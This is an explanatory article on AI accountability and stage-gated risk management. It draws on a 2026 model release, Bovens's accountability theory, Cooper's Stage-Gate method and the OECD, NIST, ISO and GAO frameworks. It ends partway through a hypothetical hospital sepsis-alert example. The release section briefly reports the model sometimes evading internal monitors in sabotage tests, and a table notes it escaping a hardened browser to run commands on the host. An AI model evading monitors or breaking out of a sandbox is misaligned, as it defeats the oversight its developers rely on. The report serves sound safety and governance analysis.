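# Accountable AI principles and stage-gated risk management

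## What are accountability, residual risk and a stage gate?

AI accountability means that the people and organisations that build or use AI have to answer for what they do with it. Governments, companies and standards bodies have included this requirement in many sets of principles, mostly in general terms. A stage gate is a decision point between two stages of a project, where work may not continue until someone with authority has judged the evidence and approved the next stage. Engineers and product managers have run projects this way for decades. Stage-gated risk management applies the method to a project's dangers as well as its costs, so an AI system moves on to further training, testing or release only when someone has agreed to take the risk that remains.

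### A release decision

On August 7, 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out "critical" cyber capabilities in Astra, a model it was testing. Critical is the higher of two danger levels in the company's Preparedness Framework, its published policy on severe risks. A model reaches that level in cybersecurity if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended real systems without human help, or plan and carry out a new kind of attack on hardened targets given only a general goal. OpenAI expanded its testing and paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security controls.

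On September 1, OpenAI confirmed in *Path to Astra* (2026) that the model met the threshold, the first of its models to do so, and judged that its new safeguards "sufficiently minimize the risk of severe harm for release". Two days later it released the model as GPT-6 Astra. Axios reported in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) that a limited set of organisations got access first, with paying customers and developers to follow within days. Only a small group of testers got the most advanced cyber abilities. In its *Safety overview* (2026), published on the day of the release, OpenAI listed many improvements and one clear deterioration. Astra's written reasoning gave monitors less information than that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and in tests where staff asked the model to carry out certain acts of sabotage, it could sometimes evade the company's internal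 monitors.

OpenAI wrote "we" throughout these announcements and did not name the person or committee that made the decision. The April 2025 version of the *Preparedness Framework* sets out a general procedure in which an internal Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations, OpenAI's leadership approves or rejects them, and a board committee oversees the result. The group can recommend release, more evaluation or stronger protections, according to *Updating our Preparedness Framework*.

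### Accountability

Whether anyone was accountable for that release depends on what the word means, and writers on AI often use it loosely. *Unraveling the Nuances of AI Accountability* (Nguyen, Lins and colleagues, 2024) cites a review in which almost half of the papers used the term without defining it. The paper starts, as many others do, from a definition by Mark Bovens, a Dutch professor of public administration who needed a way to establish whether the institutions of the European Union lacked accountability.

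*Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (Bovens, 2007) describes accountability as a relation between two parties, which Bovens calls the actor and the forum. The actor must explain what it has done and give its reasons, the forum can question the actor and judge the answers, and the actor "may face consequences". All of these elements are required. The actor can be a person or an organisation, and the forum can be a superior, a parliament, a court, an audit office or a journalist. The obligation may be informal, and an organisation may impose it on itself, as with a voluntary audit, but an actor who is free to give any account it likes, or none, is not accountable in this sense.

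Bovens includes consequences in accountability, although some scholars require only reporting and debate. He does so because the possibility of a sanction, even if never imposed, separates being held to account from the non-committal supply of information. The consequences can be mild. An ombudsman who cannot fine anybody may still get a wrong put right, and an audit office that exposes waste usually relies on parliament to act. Bovens also counts a veto as a consequence, since it lets the forum block or amend the actor's decision. This matters for gates because a veto is a gatekeeper's main power.

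Accountability is easily confused with responsibility and liability. Responsibility is a duty to see to something. An engineer responsible for testing a safeguard has that duty even if nobody ever asks how the test went. The two ideas are harder to separate in languages such as French, German, Dutch and Japanese, which have no exact equivalent of "accountability" as distinct from "responsibility". Liability is a legal obligation to compensate someone or bear a penalty. A court that imposes liability is a forum, but liability does not always depend on a justification of conduct. Under strict liability, a manufacturer can owe damages for a defective product however carefully it behaved.

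Transparency gives a forum information, and Bovens regards it as a prerequisite for accountability. It is not sufficient, because it doesn't require anyone in particular to scrutinize that information. For AI, Nguyen and colleagues distinguish transparency, a passive offer to "see for yourself how it works", from accountability, an active explanation of how it works and why. OpenAI's posts about Astra were fairly transparent, including about the model's weaknesses, but a reader who found them unconvincing could only complain and had no right to an answer.

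Control is broader than accountability. Orders, budgets and laws all direct conduct without requiring anyone to explain anything. A company might use software that automatically blocks any model scoring above a set number on a test of hacking ability. This may be very good control, but it becomes accountability only when somebody has to defend the choice of test, or the decision to override the block, to people who can reject the defence.

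Finding the right actor can be as hard as finding a forum. Many people handle a policy before it takes effect, and people leave before the results are in, so outsiders cannot tell who contributed what. Bovens discusses this as the problem of many hands. A forum can hold the whole organisation to account, or the person at the top, or every member, or each individual in proportion to what they did. Bovens considers the last option, individual accountability, the fairest, but it requires working out who did what. Nguyen and colleagues point out that this is harder than usual with AI systems, because developers, managers, companies and users are all involved and the systems are opaque.

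"Accountability" also has an older, vaguer use as praise. In *Two Concepts of Accountability* (2010), Bovens separates accountability as a virtue from accountability as a mechanism. In the virtue sense, an accountable organisation is open, fair and responsive, and takes its duties seriously. This virtue is hard to measure because its standards differ between roles and political outlooks. It is also easy to invoke. Bovens cites a survey of bills in the US Congress between 2001 and 2006, in which 50 to 70 bills per two-year term had "accountability" in the title and most of them rarely used the word again.

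Accountability as a mechanism is a relation between an actor and a forum. People can check whether it exists by asking whether the forum is independent of the actor, whether it can get the information it needs, and whether anything happens when it is dissatisfied. An organisation may have the virtue of accountability without the mechanism if it behaves well but nobody can make it do so, and it may also have the mechanism without the virtue. A stage gate is a mechanism, so it should be judged by whether this relation holds, however conscientious the people involved are.

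### Risk, and what remains of it

The account given at a gate is mostly about risk. ISO 31000 is the usual reference for how organisations handle risk. It is a set of guidelines from the International Organization for Standardization for any kind of organisation and any kind of risk. Its core is a cycle of steps that an organisation repeats as it learns more, while consulting the people concerned and keeping records. The Astra case fits the steps well enough to illustrate them.

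| Step | What the organisation does | Example from Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Set criteria | Decides in advance which risks matter and how much is too much | A written definition of the Critical level |
| Identify | Works out what could go wrong, and by what route | Attackers misuse the model, or the model takes unauthorised actions itself |
| Analyse | Estimates how likely and how serious each outcome is | Benchmarks and expert tests, in one of which Astra broke out of a hardened browser and ran commands on the host computer |
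| Evaluate | Compares the estimate with the criteria | OpenAI concludes that Astra meets the Critical threshold |
| Treat | Avoids the risk, reduces it, shares it or knowingly keeps it | Training to refuse harmful requests, detection of misuse, limited access |
| Monitor | Checks that the treatment works and that nothing has changed | A round-the-clock programme investigates new ways past the safeguards |

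Inherent risk is the risk before an organisation applies any safeguards, and residual risk is what remains afterwards. The Critical threshold concerns what a model can do, which is close to inherent risk, whereas the judgement of September 1 concerned residual risk. Crossing the threshold therefore meant that OpenAI needed much stronger safeguards before it could release the model, but it did not forbid release.

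Residual risk is hard to estimate by testing each safeguard separately, because separate tests don't show whether the safeguards fail on the same requests. On its own set of attempts to trick the model into giving forbidden cyber help, OpenAI found that Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The other 8.5% got past Astra's refusals. A second layer of software looks for misuse. Suppose, for illustration, that it misses one harmful request in ten. If the two layers fail independently, 0.085 × 0.10, or 0.85%, of the requests get past both. If the tricks that work on the model also tend to work on the software, the share can be as high as 8.5%, and the second layer then adds no protection.

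Even with a reliable figure for the share of attacks that get through, estimating the risk requires knowing how many attackers will try, how many will try again after a refusal, and how much damage a success would do. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* defines harm as severe when thousands of people are killed or gravely injured, or when the economic damage runs to hundreds of billions of dollars. Even a very small probability of harm on that scale may be too large.

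Residual risk is too large when it exceeds an organisation's risk tolerance, the amount of residual risk it is ready to bear in pursuit of its aims. Some industries express tolerance as a number, such as a maximum rate of fatal failures per hour of operation. OpenAI expresses it in words, requiring that safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk, so the tolerance depends largely on the judgement of whoever decides what is sufficient.

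Risk acceptance is an authorised person's recorded decision that a project will go ahead despite a stated residual risk. Risk tolerance, by contrast, is a policy. Acceptance connects risk management to accountability because the record ties a named person to a particular risk on a particular date. If things go wrong, a forum knows whom to ask and what that person knew at the time. OpenAI told the public a good deal about the residual risk in Astra but did not name anyone as having accepted it.

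ISO 31000 defines risk as the effect of uncertainty on objectives, and those objectives belong to the organisation managing the risk. Harm to people outside the organisation counts as a risk if the organisation has an objective to avoid it, or if it will lead to a lawsuit or scandal for the organisation. An organisation could therefore complete every step of the cycle and still leave other people exposed to most of the danger.

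### Stage gates

The history of the stage gate shows the same limit. Phased approval of large projects goes back at least to the 1960s, when the American space agency NASA divided its engineering projects into phases and reviewed each project between them. Reviewers judged whether a project was ready for the next phase but, according to Robert Cooper's *Stage-Gate®* (2026), not whether it was still worth doing.

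Cooper, a Canadian professor of marketing and management, added that question. Early in his career he studied how successful teams in leading companies took new products from idea to launch, and he turned what he saw into a playbook. *Structuring and managing the new product development process*, by Bergmann and Smolnik, dates a forerunner to 1985 and the name "Stage-Gate" to 1988. It credits Cooper's 1990 version as the basis for most product development processes in industry. Cooper, who still advises companies on the method, cites a 2010 benchmarking study in which 88% of American firms that develop new products used some form of it. A later worldwide survey put the share using this or a similar structured process at about 54%, though neither figure shows how much the process improves results.

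The full version has a discovery phase, in which a company collects ideas, and then five stages: concept, business case, development, testing and launch. Each stage is meant to produce information. In the concept stage, a team might spend a few weeks on desk research to find out whether anyone would want the product. In the testing stage, it runs field trials. Each stage has a gate before it and costs more than the previous stage.

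A gate has three parts. The team brings deliverables, such as test results, financial analyses and a plan for the next stage, and it knows well ahead what these have to be. The gatekeepers, senior managers who control the money and staff that the project needs, judge it against criteria. Some of these are conditions that a project must meet, and failing one is enough to stop it. Others are desirable qualities that help the gatekeepers rank projects against each other. Then the gatekeepers decide, and Cooper lists four typical outcomes:

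- Go: the project enters the next stage, with a budget, people and a date for the next gate.
- Kill: the project ends.
- Hold: the project waits, for instance until money or some missing condition is in place.
- Recycle: the team goes back and does part of the last stage again.

OpenAI's August 7 step looks like a partial hold with some recycling, since the company sent Astra back for more tests and stronger safeguards. The September decision was a conditional go. Cooper's short list has no separate category for this, although he had already proposed situational, conditional "fuzzy gates" in an earlier article, partly because he found the existing systems too slow and bureaucratic.

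The purpose of stage gates is financial. Cooper compares the process to five-card stud poker, in which the bets grow as the players see more cards. Bergmann and Smolnik report that he also compares it to buying cheap options on an investment before deciding whether to continue with it. In a made-up example, a company can study an idea for $1 million and then build it for $10 million, with a 30% chance of success that would bring in $30 million. If the company commits the whole $11 million at the start, it expects to lose $2 million (0.3 × 30 − 11). If it puts a gate after the study, and the study reliably shows whether the product will succeed, the company pays for the study every time but builds only the winners, so it expects to gain $5 million (0.3 × (30 − 10) − 1).

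Suppose next that every successful launch also does $40 million of damage to people who never dealt with the company. The expected damage is $12 million, so on average the project leaves the world $7 million worse off. The company still expects to gain $5 million, so the gatekeepers still vote to go, and by their criteria they are correct. Cooper's criteria cover a project's readiness and its value to the business. He designed gates to allocate investment well, and he calls them a way of managing risk because they limit what the company can lose. Protecting third parties requires other criteria, and probably other gatekeepers, because managers who expect to profit from a launch are poorly placed to judge the harm it might do to others.

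Inside the company, a gate of this kind fits Bovens's definition fairly well. The project team is the actor and the gatekeepers are the forum. The team has to explain itself and answer questions, and it faces consequences because the gatekeepers can kill the project. Accountability in Bovens's sense looks back at what an actor has done, whereas Cooper, in *The Stage-Gate Model*, insists that gates are "forward-looking" and commit resources to what comes next. The two are compatible in practice. Bovens mentions ministers, notably in Denmark, who must justify their position to a parliamentary committee before they leave for a meeting in Brussels, and who may have to change it if the committee is not persuaded. A gate can work in the same way, with the team answering for the stage it has finished and defending the one it proposes.

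A stage gate can produce paperwork without making anyone accountable, because nothing in its design requires the gatekeepers to explain their decision to a regulator, a court or the people who will live with the product. If a release goes badly, the file may contain every required document and the meeting's approval, but no record of who judged the danger acceptable or why. Bovens describes a related failure in public administration, the "accountability trap", in which officials under heavy scrutiny can get better at satisfying the forum's requirements without getting better at the work itself. A project team that faces a gate every few months has the same incentive to focus on meeting requirements.

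## What do the established accountability principles ask of an organisation?

Four widely used texts describe what accountability for AI should involve. The earliest is the *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019) from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of 38 mostly wealthy countries. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, published an accountability framework for AI in June 2021. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US agency that develops standards and measurement methods, published its *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* in 2023. The fourth text is ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard from December 2023.

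All four are voluntary unless a law, regulator or contract makes them binding. Together they support eight duties for an organisation that wants to be accountable for its AI. They mostly leave the hardest judgement, whether the remaining risk is acceptable, to the organisation that wants to go ahead.

### The OECD principle

Accountability is the last of the OECD's five principles for trustworthy AI, and in 2019 it was a single sentence. "AI actors", meaning the organisations and individuals who play an active part in an AI system's lifecycle, should be accountable for the system's proper functioning and for respecting the other principles. That sentence is now paragraph (a) of Principle 1.5, but on its own it gives an organisation little guidance on what to do.

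In May 2024 ministers expanded the passages on traceability and risk management and moved them into the accountability principle. Under the new paragraph (b), AI actors should track datasets, processes and decisions so that people can analyse the system's outputs and respond to inquiries. Under paragraph (c), they should continually apply systematic risk management to each phase of the lifecycle, working with suppliers and users where appropriate. The phases run from planning and data collection, through building, testing and deployment, to operation and retirement.

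Managing risk in each phase resembles stage-gating, but the phases can overlap and repeat, and the principle has no decision point between them. A company could update its list of risks in every phase without asking permission to start the next one.

The OECD's separate explanation, *Accountability (Principle 1.5)*, describes accountability as an expectation that guides conduct and allows people to explain the reasons for their decisions. It also implies acting after a bad outcome to get a better one next time. An organisation can demonstrate accountability by documenting key decisions or "conducting or allowing auditing where justified". This covers the actor's half of Bovens's definition fairly well. The forum's half is mostly missing, because the principle mentions responses to inquiry without specifying who may inquire or what happens if the answer is poor.

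The wording also leaves much open to interpretation, because what each of the three paragraphs requires depends on the context and on the actor's role, its ability to act or the state of the art. An OECD recommendation commits governments politically to do their best, but it is not legally binding.

### NIST's four functions

NIST's *AI RMF Core* (2023) is much more detailed. It divides risk management into four functions (GOVERN, MAP, MEASURE and MANAGE) and breaks these into 72 numbered outcomes that an organisation should achieve. One example is a bank that wants a model to decide loan applications.

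GOVERN concerns the organisation as a whole. The bank should define roles, train its staff, keep an inventory of its AI systems and plan how to retire them. One group of outcomes, GOVERN 2, deals with accountability structures. Under GOVERN 2.3, "Executive leadership of the organization takes responsibility for decisions about risks" in developing and deploying AI. The bank's engineers may estimate how often the model will turn down people who would have repaid, but its executives are responsible for the decision to accept that error rate.

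In MAP, the bank establishes the context by writing down what the model is for, which laws apply, whom it could affect, and how likely and how large each effect is. It also documents its risk tolerance, under MAP 1.5. It should then know enough to make "an initial go/no-go decision" on whether to design, develop or deploy the system. It might find, for instance, that a simpler scoring method would be enough.

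MEASURE covers testing before deployment and regularly afterwards. The bank would check the model's accuracy, security, privacy and fairness, and record any risks it cannot measure. Under MEASURE 2.6, it has to show that the system is safe, that the residual risk is within the bank's tolerance, and that the system can fail safely.

Under MANAGE, the bank acts on what it has learned. MANAGE 1.1 calls on it to determine whether the system achieves its purpose and "whether its development or deployment should proceed". NIST's *Manage*, a chapter of the playbook that accompanies the framework, advises organisations to formally weigh a system's negative risks against its benefits at this point. The bank then plans a response to each important risk. It documents the residual risk, ensures that someone can switch the model off, and prepares for incidents.

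GOVERN 2.3 and MANAGE 1.1 together come close to a gate, with a decision on whether to proceed and senior people responsible for it. But the wording of MANAGE 1.1, "a determination is made", does not specify who makes it. Organisations may also perform the functions in any order and choose which outcomes to adopt, so there is no fixed point at which work has to wait for a decision.

On December 9, 2026, NIST (2026) released a draft of the framework's successor, the "SI Risk Management Framework 2.0", for public comment. SI stands for super intelligence. NIST's topic page *Super intelligence* (2017), last modified in September 2026, lists the existing AI framework under the same term. Despite its name, the new framework probably won't apply only to machines that outperform people. The OCC (2026), which supervises national banks in the US, uses "Super Intelligence" in a document for its examiners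 that covers everyday work such as credit decisions, fraud detection and customer service.

An image accompanying the draft's announcement still shows the four functions. In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the White House had told NIST to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion. That instruction applies directly to GOVERN 3, which concerns workforce diversity. GOVERN 2.3 and MANAGE 1.1 mention none of those subjects, though NIST could still change both provisions for other reasons. Version 1.0 remains the latest finished text.

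### ISO/IEC 42001 and the GAO framework

ISO/IEC 42001 sets requirements for an organisation's AI management system, which is the set of policies and processes it uses to manage AI. An outside auditor can check whether an organisation meets these requirements and issue a certificate. Top management must adopt an AI policy and assign responsibilities and authority. The organisation must assess its AI risks, plan how to treat them, and assess how its systems could affect individuals, groups and society. Designated managers must approve the treatment plan and accept the residual risks, which is the clearest requirement for risk acceptance in the four texts.

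An annex to the standard lists 38 controls, such as recording where data came from and keeping event logs. An organisation can leave out a control if it justifies the omission in writing. The accompanying guidance suggests that developers consider release criteria and the sign-offs needed at various stages, which more or less describes stage gates. But a company can be certified without following this guidance.

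The certificate also applies to the management system, not to a particular product. An auditor could confirm that the bank's managers followed the proper procedure when they accepted the loan model's risk, but would not have to judge whether they were right to accept it.

The GAO wrote its framework for both auditors and the people they audit. It has four principles (governance, data, performance and monitoring) and 31 key practices, each with questions for managers and procedures for auditors. One practice is to define roles and the delegation of authority, so an auditor would look for documents that establish who had authority over the system. For federal agencies, this framework comes closest of the four frameworks to accountability in Bovens's sense, because the GAO can question an agency and report its findings to Congress. A private company that adopts the framework has no such forum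 unless it arranges for one.

### Eight duties

The eight duties below are a synthesis, and none of the four texts contains this exact list. "Partly" means a text supports a weaker or narrower version of the duty.

| Duty | OECD | NIST | ISO/IEC 42001 | GAO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A named owner for each risk decision | Omitted; actors are accountable according to their roles | Partly; executives are responsible as a group | Partly; designated managers accept residual risk | Partly; defined roles and delegated authority |
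| Recorded reasons | Partly; only in the separate explanation | Partly; records of risks and responses | Partly; written justification for the choice of controls | Partly; records of design and data choices |
| Traceability | Yes; datasets, processes and decisions | Partly; records of tests, with data provenance encouraged | Yes; data provenance and event logs | Yes; data sources, monitoring results and corrections |
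| Independent challenge | Omitted from the principle; audits "where justified" in the explanation | Partly; colleagues outside the development team are enough | Yes; impartial internal audits | Yes; audit procedures for every practice |
| Scrutiny in proportion to risk | Partly; effort varies with context | Yes; most thorough where life is at stake | Yes; treatment follows from the risk assessment | Partly; a risk management plan specific to AI |
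| Authority to stop | Partly; override and decommissioning | Yes; a decision on proceeding, and a way to deactivate | Partly; managers can withhold approval | Partly; human supervision |
| A continuing duty after release | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Redress for those affected | Partly; information for challenging an output | Partly; a process for appeals | Partly; a channel for reporting harm | Omitted from the key practices |

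A named owner is a person who answers for a particular risk decision. "Executive leadership" in GOVERN 2.3 could mean a dozen people, which brings back the problem of many hands. NIST (2023) also includes in transparency how and when deployment decisions were made "and by whom", so the records could identify a person. The designated managers in ISO/IEC 42001 are a closer match. None of these texts requires one name for each decision, so the duty to name an owner goes slightly further than all of them.

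Recorded reasons and traceability are easy to confuse. Traceability lets someone reconstruct what happened, including which data and tests the team used and what it decided. Reasons explain why the decision seemed right at the time. The bank's files might show that a committee approved the loan model on March 3 after seeing a 4% error rate, but not why 4% was good enough. The OECD is strong on traceability but leaves reasons to its separate explanation. NIST asks organisations to document risks, tolerances and planned responses, but MANAGE 1.1, which covers the decision on whether to proceed, does not require a written record. NIST partly fills this gap in its playbook by suggesting that an organisation record which risks it has accepted and how it accepts them.

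Independent challenge is critical review by people who neither built the system nor gain from its approval. Under MEASURE 1.3, regular assessments should involve independent assessors "and/or" internal experts who were not front-line developers. The bank could therefore use a data scientist from another team, whose bonus may depend on the same launch. ISO/IEC 42001 requires organisations to choose internal auditors who can be objective and impartial, but these auditors mainly check whether the organisation follows its own procedures. Only the GAO gives outsiders questions and procedures for examining the AI system itself.

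Scrutiny in proportion to risk means examining more dangerous systems more closely. NIST calls for the most thorough risk management where a system could cause serious injury or death. Where life or liberty is at stake, it advises developers and deployers to "consider" adjusting their accountability practices, which is weak language for such a case. GOVERN 1.3, however, bases the level of risk management on the organisation's own risk tolerance. A company that tolerates a lot of risk could use this to justify checking less, even if the possible harm to others is large.

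Authority to stop has to cover both projects in development and systems already running. MANAGE 1.1 applies to projects in development. MANAGE 2.4 applies to running systems and calls for assigned responsibilities and working mechanisms to deactivate those whose performance or outcomes are "inconsistent with intended use". This criterion is too narrow, because a system can do harm while working exactly as its owner intended. OECD Principle 1.4 has a better one, under which people should be able to override, repair or decommission a system that risks causing undue harm or behaves in undesired ways.

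The four texts agree most on the duty to keep monitoring a system after release. A loan model trained in good times may become less accurate in a recession, a problem called drift, so a test before launch cannot show that the model will stay accurate. NIST includes user feedback, incident response, change management and decommissioning in its plans for monitoring, and the GAO devotes one of its four principles to monitoring. The GAO also advises agencies to work out the conditions under which they may expand a system beyond its current use. This advice is useful for gates because a system can become riskier simply because its owner gives it more to do.

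Redress gets the weakest support. Under Principle 1.3, people harmed by an AI system's output should get information that lets them challenge it. NIST's MEASURE 3.3 goes further, calling for processes that let users and affected communities report problems and "appeal system outcomes". The equivalent control in ISO/IEC 42001 is a way for outsiders to report adverse effects. A rejected loan applicant could use any of these to complain, but none of the texts entitles the applicant to a new decision or to compensation.

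### What the texts leave open

The most important omission is a limit on how much risk the bank may tolerate. MAP 1.5 and MEASURE 2.6 together only require the bank to set a tolerance and stay within it. Suppose the bank decides to tolerate wrongly refusing 2% of the applicants who would have repaid, and tests put the model's rate at 3%. Among 100,000 such applicants, the model would wrongly refuse 1,000 more people than the bank's limit allows. The bank could improve the model, but it could also pass the same model by raising the limit to 4%.

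NIST advises organisations to review their risk tolerances regularly and recalibrate them as needed. Changing a tolerance is reasonable when a bank has learned something new about the harm, for example that most refused applicants quickly get an equivalent loan elsewhere. But the framework has no rule for distinguishing such a revision from one made to get a favoured project approved.

MANAGE 1.4 also asks organisations to document residual risks, but only those to "downstream acquirers of AI systems and end users". A rejected loan applicant is neither, because the bank acquires the model and its staff use it. The bank should already have considered effects on applicants under MAP 5, but the outcome specifically about residual risk doesn't mention them.

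Under the first part of the 2023 framework, an organisation should safely stop development and deployment when severe harm is already happening or catastrophic risks are present, until it can manage the risks sufficiently. But the organisation itself judges whether its risks have reached that level and whether it has since brought them under control.

The texts also do not require any specific person to refuse a risk. GOVERN 2.3 makes executives responsible for a risk decision whichever way they decide, and ISO/IEC 42001 lets designated managers withhold approval but sets no level of risk at which they must. The texts provide few consequences if nobody refuses a risk that somebody should have refused. A certification body can withdraw an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate from a company that breaks its own procedures, but not simply because the company accepted a great deal of risk. The GAO can criticise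 an agency before Congress. The other two texts provide for no sanctions.

There are good reasons to leave some of this to context. NIST designed its framework for organisations of every size and sector, and for any use of AI. A 2% error rate may be fine for a spam filter but disastrous for software that doses a drug, so no single limit would suit both. Some choices also depend on values. NIST points out that analysis can reveal a conflict between, say, privacy and accuracy, but not how much of one to give up for the other.

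More specialised bodies can then fill in the details. NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework* page lists a 2024 supplement on generative AI and an April 2026 concept note for another on critical infrastructure. The OCC's document for bank examiners has its own risk tiers and a component on internal audit and independent challenge. A banking regulator can judge how closely to examine a loan model better than people drafting rules that must also work for hospitals and toy makers.

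The objection is that this flexibility lets an organisation comply without being answerable to anyone. The bank could set a generous tolerance, have a friendly colleague review the tests, record the residual risk and get an executive to sign. It could also open an appeals channel and reject every appeal. It could then plausibly claim to have followed NIST's framework. The framework gives applicants no right to know why the bank thought the error rate acceptable, and it sets no penalty for an executive who gives them a bad answer.

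This objection is right about answerability, and the argument from context doesn't answer it. The differences between a spam filter and drug-dosing software justify different risk limits and different amounts of evidence, but not leaving out who made a decision, why, or which forum can question it. A small firm may be unable to afford an independent reviewer for every minor tool, and under proportionate scrutiny it wouldn't have to hire one, but it could still record who approved each tool and why in a few minutes.

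## How does each principle become part of a gate?

An accountability duty becomes part of a stage gate when a project cannot pass the gate without meeting it. For example, gatekeepers can refuse to consider a team's evidence package (the documents and test results it has to submit) until the package contains the name of the AI system's owner. A company policy that every AI system should have an owner does not make ownership part of the gate, because a project without an owner can still go ahead.

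The table below applies this test to the eight duties. Its last column lists signs that an organisation has the paperwork for a duty but isn't fulfilling it. *LAAF* (Chaturvedi, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026) reviews 122 studies on accountability in applications of large language models and warns that documentation is the easiest mechanism to put in place and the easiest to mistake for accountability.

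| Duty | Gate element | Record it leaves | Sign that it exists only on paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| A named owner for each risk decision | The project waits until one person signs for the decision | Name, role, date and the residual risk accepted | A committee signs, or someone who could not have refused |
| Recorded reasons | Gatekeepers write down why the evidence meets each acceptance criterion | A decision note, with rejected options and dissent | Every file contains the same wording |
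| Traceability | Approval covers one version of the data, model and settings | Version numbers and a log that links them to the decision | The version in use differs from the approved one |
| Independent challenge | A reviewer from outside the project examines the evidence before the decision | The reviewer's objections and the team's replies | Objections never change anything |
| Scrutiny in proportion to risk | A risk tier, set at intake, determines how much evidence later gates require | The tier and the reasons for it | Nearly every project lands in the lowest tier |
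| Authority to stop | Gatekeepers can refuse, and a named person can switch the system off | Stop conditions, refusals and shutdown drills | The committee has never delayed or refused a project |
| A continuing duty after release | Approval expires on a date or after a specified change | Monitoring reports and the date of the next review | Reports arrive, but no result would trigger action |
| Redress for those affected | Release waits until a complaints route outside the project is working | Complaints, replies and corrections | Affected people do not know the system exists, or complaints go back to the project team |

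### From duty to gate element

A gate needs to name the person who will run the system and a different person who will approve it. *Operationalizing AI-Enabled Cardiovascular Biomarkers*, a proposal for hospitals, has a named clinician own the tool and an oversight body authorise it. An owner who also approved the tool would have no one to answer to. *The SMART+ Framework for AI Systems* (2025) recommends a RACI matrix, a chart of who is responsible for doing a piece of work, who is accountable for it, and whom to consult and inform. The chart helps only if the "accountable" column names one person for each decision. That person must also be able to refuse approval. Chaturvedi and colleagues contrast substantive review, in which someone questions the evidence, with "ceremonial" sign-off, which is more likely when reviewers are overloaded or the AI's output is very fluent.

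Recorded reasons link the evidence to the acceptance criteria, the conditions that gatekeepers set before they see results. Duke Health's *Real-World Readiness Checkpoint* (2024), a draft form from a hospital system in North Carolina, begins with a "recommendation and rationale to proceed" and an assessment of the possible effects of false positives and false negatives. A useful rationale includes specific claims that a critic can dispute, such as an estimate of how many needless alerts a nurse can handle. If every file states only that the benefits outweigh the risks, nobody can later work out what the gatekeepers believed or where they went wrong.

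Traceability ties an approval to one version of a system. Chaturvedi and colleagues point out that a model card, a short description of a model and its limits, may describe a release accurately while further training or new prompts have changed the system in use. The changed system has to count as unapproved at the gate. For vendor software, *Operationalizing AI-Enabled Cardiovascular Biomarkers* advises hospitals to keep their own record of the deployed version.

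Independent challenge is harder to verify from a file. *The Moral Check* (2026), which grades how well organisations govern AI, has a level called "cosmetic compliance" for organisations that use checkbox questionnaires, accept vendors' unverifiable statements about themselves and have no automated enforcement at their gates. Automated enforcement is the least convincing of these tests, because software can block every model that misses a threshold and still protect nobody if the project team chose an easy threshold. The history of objections is better evidence of independent challenge, because it records who raised them, how the team replied and whether anything changed.

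Proportionate scrutiny usually means sorting work into risk tiers. *Artificial Intelligence for Automated Recognition of Hepatocystic Anatomy During Laparoscopic Cholecystectomy*, a review of software that identifies anatomy during gallbladder surgery, proposes requiring stronger evidence the closer the output is to an irreversible surgical action. *A Practical SAFE-AI Framework for Small and Medium-Sized Enterprises* (Nemteanu, Mancebo and colleagues, 2025) uses a cruder split for small medical AI firms. Work that could affect patients or clinicians goes through ethical review, while work that affects only people inside the firm skips it. This saves effort, but the firm sorts the work in its own planning meetings, where people have deadlines and a reason to avoid the review. Someone outside the project should at least check a sample.

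Authority to stop includes Cooper's kill, hold and recycle decisions and the power to switch off a system already in use. Chaturvedi and colleagues note that a committee can meet without any record of it changing a deployment decision. A committee that has never refused a project may still have authority, because teams may withdraw poor projects before the meeting. Delays, conditions and withdrawals therefore also count as evidence of that authority.

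The continuing duty requires an approval that can expire. *Operationalizing AI-Enabled Cardiovascular Biomarkers* lists new devices, altered data inputs, shifts in the patient population and redesigned workflows as reasons to reassess a tool. The monitoring plan on Duke Health's form includes criteria for updating or retiring a tool. Many frameworks omit this stage. *Beyond Model Development in Healthcare AI* cites a 2024 review by Khan and colleagues of 25 frameworks for putting clinical AI into practice, which found that 84% covered planning but only 24% covered improvement after deployment.

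For redress, gatekeepers can check before release that affected people will know about the system and can complain to someone with the power to correct a decision. Someone else has to judge the complaints, because many will be about what the gatekeepers approved.

This can be done with little paperwork. *ONRAMP-AI-VRAR*, a proposed protocol for AI in virtual-reality psychotherapy, uses a two-page form and a short checklist that covers whether performance has worsened for any group and whether the stop rules still work. AI Forum New Zealand's *Formalise AI Lifecycle Controls, Roles & Approval Gates* suggests adding approval roles and minimum documents to the project tools an organisation already uses.

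### A sepsis alert at five gates

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and patients generally do better with early treatment. Suppose a hospital wants software that monitors patients' records and alerts a nurse when sepsis looks likely. The hospital, its staff and all the figures in this example are invented.

Before anyone builds a model, the hospital sets three acceptance criteria:

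- The alert must find at least 85% of sepsis cases.
- It must raise at most 5 alerts for each true case it finds, counting correct and false alerts together.
- The share of cases it finds must differ by at most 5 percentage points between patient groups.

The first two criteria conflict. A more sensitive alert finds more cases, but it also sends nurses to more patients who don't have sepsis, and nurses who see mostly false alerts may start ignoring all alerts.

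| Gate | Decision | Who signs | What goes on record | Who may object |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Intake | Whether to start the project | Chief quality officer | Purpose, clinical owner, risk tier and acceptance criteria | Any clinician, and the patient representative |
| 2. Design and data | Whether to build the model as planned | Chair of the AI committee | Data sources, definition of sepsis and rejected alternatives | Privacy officer and patient representative |
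| 3. Validation | Whether the model is good enough for a pilot | Chair of the AI committee | Results for each criterion and patient group, with objections | A statistician from outside the project |
| 4. Pilot | Whether ward staff may start to see alerts | Chief medical officer | Pilot wards, training, stop rule and accepted residual risk | Nurses and doctors on the pilot wards |
| 5. Full use | Whether to extend the alert to other wards | Chief medical officer | Results for each ward, conditions and review date | Ward managers, and patients through the complaints office |

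At intake, the head of emergency medicine becomes the clinical owner. The chief quality officer approves the project and puts it in the highest risk tier, because a patient can die if a case is missed. Duke Health has a real version of this gate. Under its *New Requirements For Algorithms that Involve Patient Care at Duke*, teams must register every electronic algorithm that may affect patient care, including simple formulas based on clinicians' consensus, so a team can't avoid oversight by arguing that its tool isn't AI.

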